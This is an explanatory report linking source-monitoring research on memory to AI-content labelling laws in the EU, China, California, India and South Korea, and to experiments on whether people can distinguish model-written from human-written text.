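# Source monitoring and AI provenance labels: what people can tell, what they remember and what labelling laws assume

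## How people work out where information came from

Source monitoring is the mental process of deciding where a piece of information came from. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, and sometimes they get it wrong. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, describe someone who raves about a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it. The speaker remembers the recommendation but has forgotten who made it. That mistake is a little embarrassing, but similar ones can be much more serious, as when a patient who only thought about taking heart medicine remembers taking it.

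This psychology has become relevant to lawmakers because AI systems can produce text, pictures, voices and video. The European Union, China, California and others now require companies to mark or label AI-made content, partly because people often cannot tell it from human work. A label here means a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. How much a label helps depends on how people use it, which involves three separate tasks.

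Suppose that on Monday a reader learns from a short article that a food additive is said to be harmful, and a notice above the article states that an AI system wrote it. While reading, the reader may form a view on whether a person or an AI system produced the article, which is an origin judgement. On Friday the claim comes up in conversation, and the reader has to work out where it came from. Crediting it to a newspaper would be a source-monitoring error, which means attributing remembered information to the wrong source. The reader also has to decide whether to believe the claim, and may or may not take the article's origin into account.

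A person who does well at one of these tasks may do badly at the others. A reader may see the notice, remember it days later and still believe the claim, perhaps rightly, since AI authorship does not make a claim false. Another reader may be very bad at telling AI prose from human prose but remember for weeks that a particular article carried a notice.

Psychologists also distinguish item memory, which is remembering that one has met something, from source memory, which is remembering where, when or how. *Boosting confidence without boosting performance* (Sanders, Cowell and colleagues, 2022) describes and uses the usual laboratory test. People study a list of words, each next to one of two pictures, such as a face or a landscape. Later they rate how sure they are that they studied each word, which measures item memory, and how sure they are which picture went with it, which measures source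 memory. The source question is harder. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, add that poor attention during study harms source memory more than it harms recognition of the item. The reader who knows the additive claim on Friday but cannot remember where it came from has item memory for the claim but lacks source memory.

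### No source tag in memory

The dominant theory of how people work out where a memory came from is the source-monitoring framework, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson published with Hashtroudi and Lindsay in 1993. It holds that people infer the source, because memory does not store a label such as "newspaper" or "dream" with what they recall. Johnson and Mitchell explain in their encyclopedia entry, *Source Monitoring*, that people make this inference by examining the qualities of what comes to mind and using their beliefs about what memories from different sources are usually like.

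The framework grew out of work on reality monitoring, a term Johnson and Raye introduced in 1981 for the way people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. Imagined events tend to leave less vivid traces of sight, time and place, and more traces of the mental work of imagining. A memory rich in visual detail therefore feels like something that happened. The 1993 framework extended this reasoning to any set of sources, including two outside ones, such as two friends, either of whom might have told a joke.

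People use several kinds of remembered detail to judge where information came from. One is perceptual. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so may credit it to radio and not to television. Time and place also help, since someone who remembers hearing a story in the car can rule out the office noticeboard. Emotion is evidence too, as is the meaning of a message, because some sources are more likely than others to have carried it. Remembered mental effort suggests that an idea came from the person's own thinking, so someone who recalls struggling towards a conclusion has reason to think it is their own.

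None of this evidence is conclusive, because the qualities overlap. Some dreams are more vivid, or more plausible, than some waking events. Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same process produces correct and incorrect attributions, so a person who makes an error need not have done anything unusual. Older findings are consistent with this. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often report later that they also heard "needle". According to the framework, they thought of the word while listening and later mistook the thought for something they had heard. In a 1973 experiment, people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and many remembered hearing that he broke it.

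People can use this evidence only if they connected it to the item when they encountered it. Mitchell and MacPherson call this binding, and they note that a single isolated feature is unlikely to produce a memory rich enough to trace to an episode. Early brain-imaging work linked binding to the hippocampus, and later work has added other regions. Anything that interferes with binding when the information arrives will make the source harder to identify later. Divided attention interferes with it, as does dwelling on one's own feelings at the expense of the details of the event. A reader can therefore notice and remember a detail without connecting it to the claim it was meant to qualify.

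### Quick judgements, slow checks and shifting criteria

Most source judgements are heuristic, meaning that people quickly assign a source to a memory from its qualities, such as vividness, without deliberating. They can also check more slowly and systematically. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party. The vividness suggests that it happened, until the person remembers that Frank was out of town that weekend.

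Which kind of judgement people use depends on their goals and on how serious a mistake would be. A witness in court has much more reason to check a source than someone passing on gossip. People also shift their criteria, the amount of evidence they require before settling on a source. Errors become more common when the criteria are lax, when people give too much weight to an uninformative detail, when they are distracted or when they have little time. All four conditions are common when people scroll through their phones.

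Where the memory itself offers too little, people reason from the content. *Source memory for advertisements* offers the example of readers who decide that they must have seen a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Guesses of this sort work well as long as the world conforms to expectations, and they go wrong when it does not. A person can make one without any memory of the original episode, so a correct answer to a source question does not prove that the person remembered anything. (Researchers use multinomial models, a family of statistical models, to separate such guesses from real source memory.)

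Confidence is a poor guide to which of the two is going on. Sanders and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Starns and Ksander in which students studied words next to a male or a female face. Some of the words also appeared twice more with a picture of a bird or a fish, which made the words more familiar but worsened memory for the face. Yet for these words, students gave 37% of their wrong answers about the face with high confidence, compared with 25% for the other words. In a second experiment the figures were 39% and 26%. Because the extra pictures had damaged source memory, Starns and Ksander could not tell whether familiarity also raises confidence in correct answers. Sanders and colleagues instead strengthened the words through a recall exercise without pictures, and found that people became more confident about the source whether their answers were right or wrong.

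### False fame

People can find something familiar after forgetting where they came across it. The best-known demonstration used the names of people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues (1989) had 36 psychology students read 40 such names aloud from a computer screen, on the pretext of measuring their pronunciation. The researchers took the names from a telephone book and from among their acquaintances. Half of the names appeared once and half appeared four times. One group then judged immediately whether each name in a new list was famous, and another group did so 24 hours later. The new list mixed the 40 names with 20 new unknown names and 60 moderately famous ones, such as runner Roger Bannister and architect Christopher Wren. For comparison, a third group judged a list that shared no names with the one they had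 read.

The students knew that every name in the reading task belonged to somebody unknown. Anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" there could be certain that he was not famous, but anyone who merely found the name familiar was likely to call him famous. So if reading a name made students more likely to call it famous, the cause had to be familiarity without memory of the source.

| Share of names that students called famous | Famous names | New unknown names | Unknown names read once | Unknown names read four times |
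|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, test at once | 64% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| First experiment, test after 24 hours | 55% | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Second experiment, fame question only | 63% | 32% | 38% | – |
| Second experiment, fame question and list question | 59% | 23% | 20% | – |

On the immediate test, the students used their memory of the source well. They were less likely to mistake a name for a famous one if they had read it once than if it was new, and they rejected it about a quarter of a second faster. A day later, names they had read once were twice as likely as new names to be mistaken for famous ones, but names they had read four times were no more likely than new ones.

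The rate for names read once rose only slightly, from 12% to 16%, and each group had just twelve students. The comparison with new names is stronger evidence, because the rate for those fell from 21% to 8%. Students on the delayed test were stricter about calling any name famous, probably, as Jacoby and colleagues suggest, to avoid mistaking names they had read for famous ones, but this did not fully prevent the mistake. Jacoby and colleagues saw a parallel with the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source gains influence with time.

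The second experiment shows that forgetting cannot fully explain the error found in the first. In it, 32 students read 150 unknown names once each and took the fame test with no delay. Only 15 of the 120 names in the test came from the reading list, so there was little to prompt anyone to check whether a name had been on it. Half of the students judged only whether each name was famous. The other half judged fame and then said whether the name had been on the list. Students who judged only fame repeated the error, calling names from the list famous more often than new names (38% against 32%). Those who also answered the list question did not (20% against 23%). Both groups had read the same kind of list under the same conditions, but the second group's task kept prompting them to consider whether they had seen each name on the list.

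Jacoby and colleagues conclude that using information and recollecting its source are separate acts. People who are busy with a problem use whatever comes to mind, and they look for its origin only if the situation makes the search worthwhile. The researchers compare this to telling the same listener a story twice, which the teller could avoid by stopping to recollect the first telling. The differences in the second experiment are modest, six points in one direction and three in the other, but the interaction was statistically reliable. This is a problem for labels, because a reader may have an AI notice in memory and never try to recall it.

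### Asking eyewitnesses where they saw it

Research on eyewitnesses reached a similar result. In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed that information people receive after an event can end up in their reports of it. In one experiment people saw slides of a red car at a stop sign or a yield sign, and some then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign. The misled group was worse at picking out the slide they had seen. Loftus first argued that the new information overwrites the original memory. Other researchers argued that both memories survive but people lose access to the original, or that the errors came largely from guessing and from participants trying to please the experimenter.

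Lindsay and Johnson proposed in 1989 that many of these people were confusing sources. *And That's the Way It Was?*, Nuest's 1993 master's thesis at Emporia State University, describes their procedure. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it, which was accurate for half of them and mentioned objects missing from the picture for the other half. They then took a surprise memory test. The yes/no version asked whether each object had appeared in the picture, and the source version asked whether it had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither. Misled participants who took the yes/no test claimed to have seen objects that they had only read about. The effect disappeared among those who took the source test.

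The wording of the yes/no question in that experiment might have led participants to say yes to objects they knew came from the text. The source test's instructions might also have acted as a warning, since they revealed that some objects had appeared only in the text. Lindsay and Johnson ran a second experiment that removed the warning and asked people whether they remembered *seeing* each object. The results were the same.

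Both experiments tested people immediately. Nuest repeated the second one with a week's delay, because real witnesses testify long after the event, and the source test still prevented the error. People with strong visual imagery remembered the picture better but were also more susceptible to the false suggestions, as expected under the framework if they had pictured what the text described. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports that among 128 older people, the misleading text also produced errors on the yes/no test but none on the source test, even though older adults generally have more difficulty with source monitoring than young ones.

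So people often still had the information they needed, and they retrieved it when asked. Two features of these experiments limit how far the finding generalises. The source test gives people a complete list of the possible sources, which nobody receives in ordinary conversation. Seeing a picture and reading a text also leave very different memories, and a person who recalls an object's colour and its position on a table has good grounds for deciding that they saw it. The test could succeed because people had such details to recall.

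### What follows for AI-made content

Two articles on the same website, one by a journalist and one by a language model, leave much the same traces in a reader's memory. Both involve reading, on the same screen, in the same typeface, perhaps within the same ten minutes. The framework holds that errors rise as sources become more alike, so it predicts that people will do badly at remembering which of the two articles was which. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, apply this reasoning to people who write with a chatbot. When suggestions go straight into a document and the writer edits them there, the finished text looks the same throughout, and little remains in it to show who wrote which sentence. (Psychologists knew the human version of this problem, unconscious plagiarism, long before chatbots.)

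Fluency may make it even harder for people to work out where information came from. In everyday use the word means polished prose, which language models produce in quantity. In memory research it means the ease with which a person processes something. Jacoby and colleagues argue that people readily misread this ease as a sign that a statement is true or an idea obvious, and Zindulka and colleagues add that writers may take it as a sign that the words are their own. It is reasonable to suppose that polished prose is also easy to process, but the laboratory work does not settle whether it makes sources harder to remember. Huang and Shanks measured fluency as the speed with which people identified single words emerging from a visual mask, and found that people were faster on the words whose source they went on to remember correctly. That result does not suggest that smooth writing impairs source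 memory.

A label gives readers information about the source that the prose does not, but memory does not store that information as a tag on the claim. At best, readers remember having seen a notice. That memory is one detail among many and is usually weak, because the notice was a few words or an icon, seen once, off to the side and unrelated in meaning to the claim. The label helps later only if the reader noticed it, linked it to the claim and tries to recall it. Sanders and colleagues raise this problem for notices that platforms already use, such as Facebook's button giving background on a publisher and YouTube's notices on videos from state-funded outlets. They worry that a person may remember the content of a false story and misremember its source.

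When the label is gone, the theory implies that people will fall back on what they think AI content is like. Someone who expects it to be clumsy will attribute a well-made AI article to a human writer, while someone who assumes that most of the web is now machine-written will attribute human writing to AI. Predicting which way people will err therefore requires knowing what they believe about AI, and those beliefs are changing quickly. If the results on faces and words carry over, repeated exposure should add false confidence. A person who has met the additive claim five times, once with a notice, may feel quite sure they read it in a newspaper.

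One explanation for source errors is that the memory of a source fades and its link to the content weakens, so errors should grow with delay. The source-monitoring framework instead emphasises how distinctive the sources were to begin with. The University of Bristol's *The suggestibility effect* tested both explanations in one large study of misleading information and concluded that memories for events do not simply fade away over time. The two explanations call for different remedies. If fading is the main problem, repeating the notice, or showing it again when somebody shares the article, would help. If similarity is the main problem, a small uniform notice will do little however often people see it, and AI content would have to look or sound different throughout. The experiments on fame and eyewitness memory suggest that asking people about the source when they use the information could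 also help, but only if some trace of the source survives in memory.

### Where the theory does not reach

The source-monitoring framework is a theory about remembered information, whereas an origin judgement concerns content that is still in front of the reader. If an AI-written article carries no label, and nothing in its style or setting reveals its origin, a reader who takes it for human work has failed to detect the source. This is not strictly a source-monitoring error, because the reader never had any information about the source to forget or confuse. A label provides that information, but the reader can later forget it. Labelling may therefore prevent the detection failure at the time of reading without preventing a memory failure days later.

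Johnson and Suengas (1989), in *Reality monitoring judgments of other people's memories*, studied judgments about someone else's memory, where the judge has only that person's account to go on. A reader wondering who wrote an article is in a comparable position and has to infer its origin from the finished text. But the reader is not inspecting the qualities of a memory. Reality monitoring relies on differences between perceived and imagined events, and these give no particular reason to expect human and machine prose to differ.

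People can name the wrong source for an article without having forgotten anything. A reader might wrongly decide on Monday that a person wrote it, and on Friday accurately remember that judgment. Researchers who ask about origin only on Friday cannot distinguish this reader from one who saw a notice of the true source and forgot it. To separate the two cases, they have to record what people thought when they read the article, or make sure that everyone knew the true source at the start.

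The framework also does little to explain how much a source should count in belief. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* points out that people leave most of their beliefs without a source tag. They may well consider a source's reliability when they form a belief, then keep the belief without a record of where it came from. In that case a label could make the reader doubt the additive claim on Monday, and it would not matter if the reader had forgotten the label by Friday. Experiments would need to test whether the doubt outlasts the memory of its cause. The false fame result gives some reason to worry, but the analogy is imperfect, as Jacoby and colleagues note when they compare their task with persuasion. Their students could be certain that a name on the list was not famous, whereas knowing that a message came from an unreliable source does not show that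 it is false. Knowing that AI wrote it is even weaker evidence.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* places source monitoring within a social and cultural context. *Individual and Cultural Reality Monitoring* describes institutions such as the press and the courts as "cultural frontal lobes", a reference to the brain regions where damage can leave patients unable to tell real events from ones they invented. A newspaper that checks a story before printing it spares its readers some of the checking. A labelling law also belongs among these institutions, but it only requires somebody to disclose where content came from and leaves readers to decide whether it is true.

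## What labelling laws require and what they assume about readers

In the EU, labels are required under Article 50 of the AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The article is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July 2026. The Commission wrote the guidelines so that regulators and companies would apply the article in the same way, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

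Article 50 divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market, or into service, under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. When a newspaper drafts an article with a commercial chatbot, the company that offers the chatbot is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer.

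| Duty | Who has it | What it covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | Chatbots, voice assistants, agents and other systems that interact directly with people | The interaction with AI is obvious |
| Mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | Synthetic audio, images, video and text | Standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter the input |
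| Label content so that people can see or hear the notice | Deployer | Deepfakes; text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text under human review and editorial responsibility; lighter rules for evident art, satire and fiction |

Each duty also has an exception for uses the law authorises for fighting crime. A further duty requires telling people when a system infers their emotions or categorises them from biometric data, but it does not concern the origin of content.

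People can see or hear a label, but a mark is a machine-readable signal, such as file metadata or an invisible watermark, that a person looking at the content does not notice. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark to meet their own labelling duty, because people should not need a technical tool to learn that a video is a deepfake.

### Chatbots and the exception for the obvious

Providers must design chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents so that people learn they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". An agent that contacts someone on a user's behalf must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for.

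Providers need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI system if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that comes from EU consumer law. They first have to work out who is likely to encounter the system, and then what an average member of that audience would notice. The European Commission wants providers to use the exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. A code assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. The exception does not cover a help-desk chatbot or a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. The Commission reasons that people may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one in conversation.

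### Marks and standard editing

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, and give people a means of detecting the marks. The duty does not cover source code, single words, captions or output that only machines will read.

Standard editing needs no mark. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar, translating a text, removing red-eye and turning a black-and-white photograph into colour. Summarising a text, inserting a person into a picture and cloning a voice do need a mark. The test is whether the change affects the meaning, style or intent of the original.

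Article 50 does not prescribe a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives the most detailed account of how to comply. Providers that sign it commit to marking image, audio, video and document files with two layers. The first is digitally signed metadata, which travels with the file, and the second is an invisible watermark in the content itself, which should remain if the metadata is lost.

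Plain text, such as text in a chat window or on a web page, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text under 200 tokens (very roughly 150 English words) needs no mark, because current techniques cannot reliably watermark text that short. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

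### Labels on deepfakes and on news

The AI Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content made or altered with AI that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include a realistic person who could plausibly exist. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because it could not mislead anyone. An advertisement that shows a real car against an AI-made landscape usually isn't one either, but an AI-made picture that makes the product itself look better can be. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so less obtrusively, for instance in the credits.

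The Act exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission's final guidelines include in this exemption individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A private citizen can therefore post a convincing fake video of a politician without a label and not breach Article 50, although other laws may apply. The exemption ends once a person regularly earns money from the activity, so a professional influencer has to label deepfakes. The provider must still mark the file in every case.

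The duty to label text is narrower, covering only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health, science and consumer safety. Even then, the deployer need not label the text if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

The Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to review the substance and, at minimum, check the facts. A spell-check or a review by another AI system does not count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

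The previous section's article about a food additive concerns public health, so a website that posted it straight from a language model would have to label it. The website could post the same text without a label if an editor had checked the facts and the publisher took responsibility for it.

### Timing, fines and the Code

People must receive the information no later than when they first interact with the system or are first exposed to the content. This applies to each person separately, so a label at the start of a video is not enough if people are likely to join halfway through. For marks, the Commission interprets first exposure differently, as the moment when somebody opens a detection tool to check the content.

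Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Deepfakes made before 2 August don't have to be labelled retroactively, but older AI text on matters of public interest needs a label if somebody publishes it after 2 August. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

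About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the section on marks. Signing does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the law, but regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies must show in some other way that they comply.

### China, California, India and South Korea

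Other jurisdictions also distinguish visible labels from hidden marks, but they differ over text and over the role of platforms.

| | Is text covered? | Who must mark or label? | Must platforms act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes for marks; for labels, only unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Providers mark, deployers label | No, the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and labels |
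| China | Yes | Services that generate content | Yes, they must verify labels |
| California | No | Large providers | From 1 January 2027 |
| India | No | Services that let people create synthetic content | Yes, large social media platforms |
| South Korea | Yes | Businesses that develop AI or offer it in products and services | No |

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require both visible labels and hidden ones, which this report calls marks (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). Services that distribute content online must verify the labelling (Mok, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Article 6 of the Measures requires platforms to tell users that content is synthetic if the file's metadata shows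 it, that it may be synthetic if only the uploader has declared it, and that it is suspected to be synthetic if the platform has only found traces of generation. Chinese readers may therefore see labels that express doubt, which Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not provide for.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool that detects whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio clip. The disclosure duties do not cover text, according to the National Law Review. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a visible label appears only if the user opts for one, so a user who wants to deceive others can leave it off. From 1 January 2027, large platforms, defined as those with over two million monthly users, must detect provenance data, the record of who or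 what made a piece of content, and disclose it to users. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 to cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video. Services that let people create such content must label it and embed metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders to declare it, check the declarations by technical means and label the content they find to be synthetic. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires AI businesses to indicate that generative AI produced an output, and to give clear notice where synthetic sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality. The Act's duties don't apply to people who only use AI or to platforms that only host what others post.

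### Assumption 1: whoever must disclose knows what AI made

By giving particular people the duty to label, the laws implicitly assume that those people know whether AI produced the content. This assumption is safest for providers, whose systems can mark output as they produce it. A deployer knows only as much as its staff and contractors tell it. Under the guidelines, a company remains the deployer when a freelancer operates an AI system on its behalf, although the freelancer may be the only one who knows which paragraphs came from a model. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves decisions about AI to the agency is not a deployer, and may publish the result without knowing how the agency made it.

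Zindulka and colleagues expect people who write with a chatbot to have trouble recalling which sentences were theirs. An employee who has to declare a week later what AI contributed is performing a source-monitoring task. For the editorial exception, the publisher also has to know whether AI changed the text before or after sign-off. Bontcheva and colleagues ask organisations that regularly publish content requiring labels to set up a process for catching missing or incorrect ones, so they evidently expect some mistakes.

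### Assumption 2: the mark or label reaches the reader

Article 50(5) requires information that is "clear and distinguishable", and the Commission adds that a notice people can easily overlook does not qualify. Signatories of the Code must place labels where people will recognise them at once, without clicking or paying sustained attention. They can use a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", with "generated" or "modified" beside it. The label may go near the headline of an article. In a video it should reappear at intervals where possible, partly so that screenshots and clips still carry it.

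These duties bind the deployer, and the content then travels through other hands. A platform that only passes on other people's content is neither provider nor deployer, so Article 50 does not oblige it to keep a label or a mark. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to do so. (The EU's Digital Services Act separately lists prominent marking of such content among the measures that the largest platforms may take against systemic risks.)

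The assumption is weaker still for marks, because readers find a mark only if they look for it. For plain text, the Code lets providers restrict watermark detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, on the grounds that the results are less reliable and could mislead. A member of the public who suspects that a model wrote an unlabelled article may therefore have no official way to check.

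### Assumption 3: readers need telling

The stated ground for much of Article 50 is that people find it increasingly difficult to distinguish synthetic content from human work. Bontcheva and colleagues make the same point, and the Commission gives it as a reason for reading the exception for obvious AI narrowly.

The exceptions still rest on the assumption that people can sometimes recognise AI without a label. Developers are expected to recognise a coding assistant, and viewers are expected to know that a picture of a flying sphinx is not a photograph. Under the Commission's standards, a chatbot provider considers an average member of the likely audience. For deepfakes, the deployer has to consider the full range of the audience, and content may need a label even if it would fool only the children or older people in it. This stricter standard makes sense if people differ a lot in their ability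 to judge origin, which experiments can test.

The exception for reviewed text assumes instead that readers do not need to know AI wrote an article if somebody has examined it and takes responsibility for it. An editor's check does not help readers tell that AI wrote the article.

### Assumption 4: readers use the label when they judge the content

The Commission says one purpose of labelling is to let people know that content comes from AI, which "will help them take informed decisions". It says that with chatbots, this knowledge should also help people avoid relying too heavily on the system and adjust their trust in what it produces. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify whether people should trust the content more or less, or by how much.

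Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label indicates artificial origin and is not meant to indicate whether the content is trustworthy. This distinction is sensible, since a deepfake label on a training video is no reason to doubt the training. But a reader who sees "AI" above a claim about a food additive will probably treat the label as a hint about the claim's reliability.

A compulsory label on a news article means that AI wrote or altered the text and, because reviewed text is exempt, that nobody has taken editorial responsibility for it after a proper check. The missing check is a better reason for caution than the use of AI. Readers could draw that conclusion only if they knew about the exemption, which the icon does not mention. If careful publishers voluntarily labelled reviewed articles, the icon would be less informative because it would appear on both checked and unchecked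 text.

### Assumption 5: one notice at first exposure is enough

The Commission says in its guidelines that, for chatbots, a single prominent notice before the first interaction is "likely to suffice in most instances", with reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice, AI companions and conversations with children. It wants users to stay aware that they are talking to an AI, but weighs this against "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often.

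For articles, pictures and videos, the assumption has to be inferred from the duty, which ends once the person has had a clear notice with the content. Where the Code requires signatories to repeat a label during a video, the reasons are late arrivals, interruptions and clips, not forgetting. Article 50 does not address what happens when a reader repeats a claim to a colleague days later, with the notice no longer in view. A footnote in the guidelines comes closest, recommending that where children are in the target audience, they be given information gradually and over time to "maximise retention by the user".

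If one notice turned out not to be enough, adding more could make people pay less attention to them. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Meta, on signing the Code, warned against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people". Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but the Commission's remark about banner blindness supports the same concern.

### Assumption 6: a missing label does not mislead

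The labelling rules also assume that people will learn something from the absence of a label, though nobody states this. The Commission says that marking should enable people to distinguish AI content from other content, and Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) takes the rules to mean that users should, in theory, understand which content AI has touched "and which hasn't".

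Under Article 50, readers can learn very little from the absence of a label. A realistic AI video may lawfully lack one because a private person posted it or because it dates from before August 2026. A news article may lack one because an editor reviewed it, and an advertisement because its text was not published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Content may also have lost its label as it was shared, or come from someone who ignored the law. Similarly, a negative result from one provider's detection tool shows only that the tool found none of that provider's marks.

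A reader who does not know this may reason that a video must be real because the platform labels AI content and this video has no label. This is the implied authenticity effect, in which unlabelled content seems more authentic because other content carries labels. The inference may seem more natural as labels become more familiar, so a partly successful law could make the effect worse. China's approach reduces the problem to the extent that its platforms detect unmarked synthetic content, but readers there can still make the same inference about fakes the platforms miss.

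### Aims that do not depend on readers

These laws would still serve some purposes even if every assumption they make about readers were wrong. The European Commission lists regulators, independent researchers, the media, platforms and rightsholders among those who benefit from marks. A platform can use software to find marked images among millions of uploads and choose which to label or investigate, even if no person notices the marks. Signatories of the Code must also let people download a digitally signed, timestamped detection result, which would be useful in a complaint to a regulator or a dispute over a fake.

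Accountability is another such aim. Publishers who want the editorial exception must check the facts of AI text and name somebody responsible, and both steps can improve an article even if its readers never learn that AI was involved. Chinese officials have described the purpose largely as control. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* summarises an article by Zhang Zhen, an engineer at the national computer emergency response centre, who presents the rules as a path to AI that is "auditable, supervised, and traceable". Traceability depends on whether the hidden label stays in the file and whether the authorities can read it.

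## Experiments on telling model-written from human-written text

The EU's labelling duties rest partly on the premise that readers cannot reliably recognise AI-written text. In many experiments, people have read texts and judged whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Most readers do little better than guessing, although some people who regularly write and edit with language models do extremely well. Comparing these results requires some care because the percentages researchers usually report leave out a good deal of information.

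### The usual design and what accuracy hides

Researchers typically collect human-written texts, have a language model write texts of similar length on the same topics, and mix the two in equal numbers. Participants then label each text as human or AI, so accuracy by chance is 50%. In the forced-choice version, participants see one text of each kind and say which is which. Chance is still 50%, but the task is easier because participants can compare the two texts.

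Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a crude summary because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Given 50 human texts and 50 AI texts, a reader who calls everything human scores 50%, and a reader who tosses a coin scores 50% on average. But the coin-tosser wrongly labels about half of the human texts as AI, which the first reader never does, and that error matters a great deal to a student being graded. Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. If 90 of the 100 texts were human, the reader who calls everything human would score 90% without being able to tell them apart.

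Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of judgement, measures the ability to tell two things apart separately from the tendency to prefer one answer. It starts from the hit rate (H), the share of AI texts that readers call AI, and the false-alarm rate (F), the share of human texts that they call AI. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the two on a standardised scale:

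d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A d′ of 0 means that readers call human texts AI as often as they call AI texts AI, and a negative d′ means that they call human texts AI more often. For a reader who favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy on an equal mixture of human and AI texts, and a d′ of 2 to about 84%.

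The leaning itself is called bias, or the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

It is zero for a reader with no preference and positive for one who favours the answer "human".

The formula for d′ gives no finite value if a reader spots every AI text or none, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could spot AI teammates in a chat. To avoid infinite values, it used a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI teammates. Researchers must also decide how to treat "not sure" answers. That experiment left them out of d′, but some other experiments count them as suspicion of AI, which raises both hits and false alarms.

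A judge can be sensitive to the difference between AI and human text and still be strongly biased towards answering "human". Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial language models to judge German chat messages, some written by students and some by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With every prompt he tried, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "human", but its confidence ratings ranked the AI messages as more AI-like than the human ones well above chance.

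### What a verdict of "AI" is worth

In a German experiment, Fiedler and Döpke gave 63 university lecturers excerpts resembling student theses and other academic writing. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, according to Ramos's review of such research, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026). *LLM or Human?* (2026) adds that AI text of professional quality was especially hard to classify.

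The hit rate is 0.57. The lecturers mistook 36% of human texts for AI, a false-alarm rate of 0.36. That gives d′ = 0.176 − (−0.358), or about 0.53. The bias is about 0.09, a slight leaning towards "human". The lecturers therefore perceived only a weak difference between the two kinds of text.

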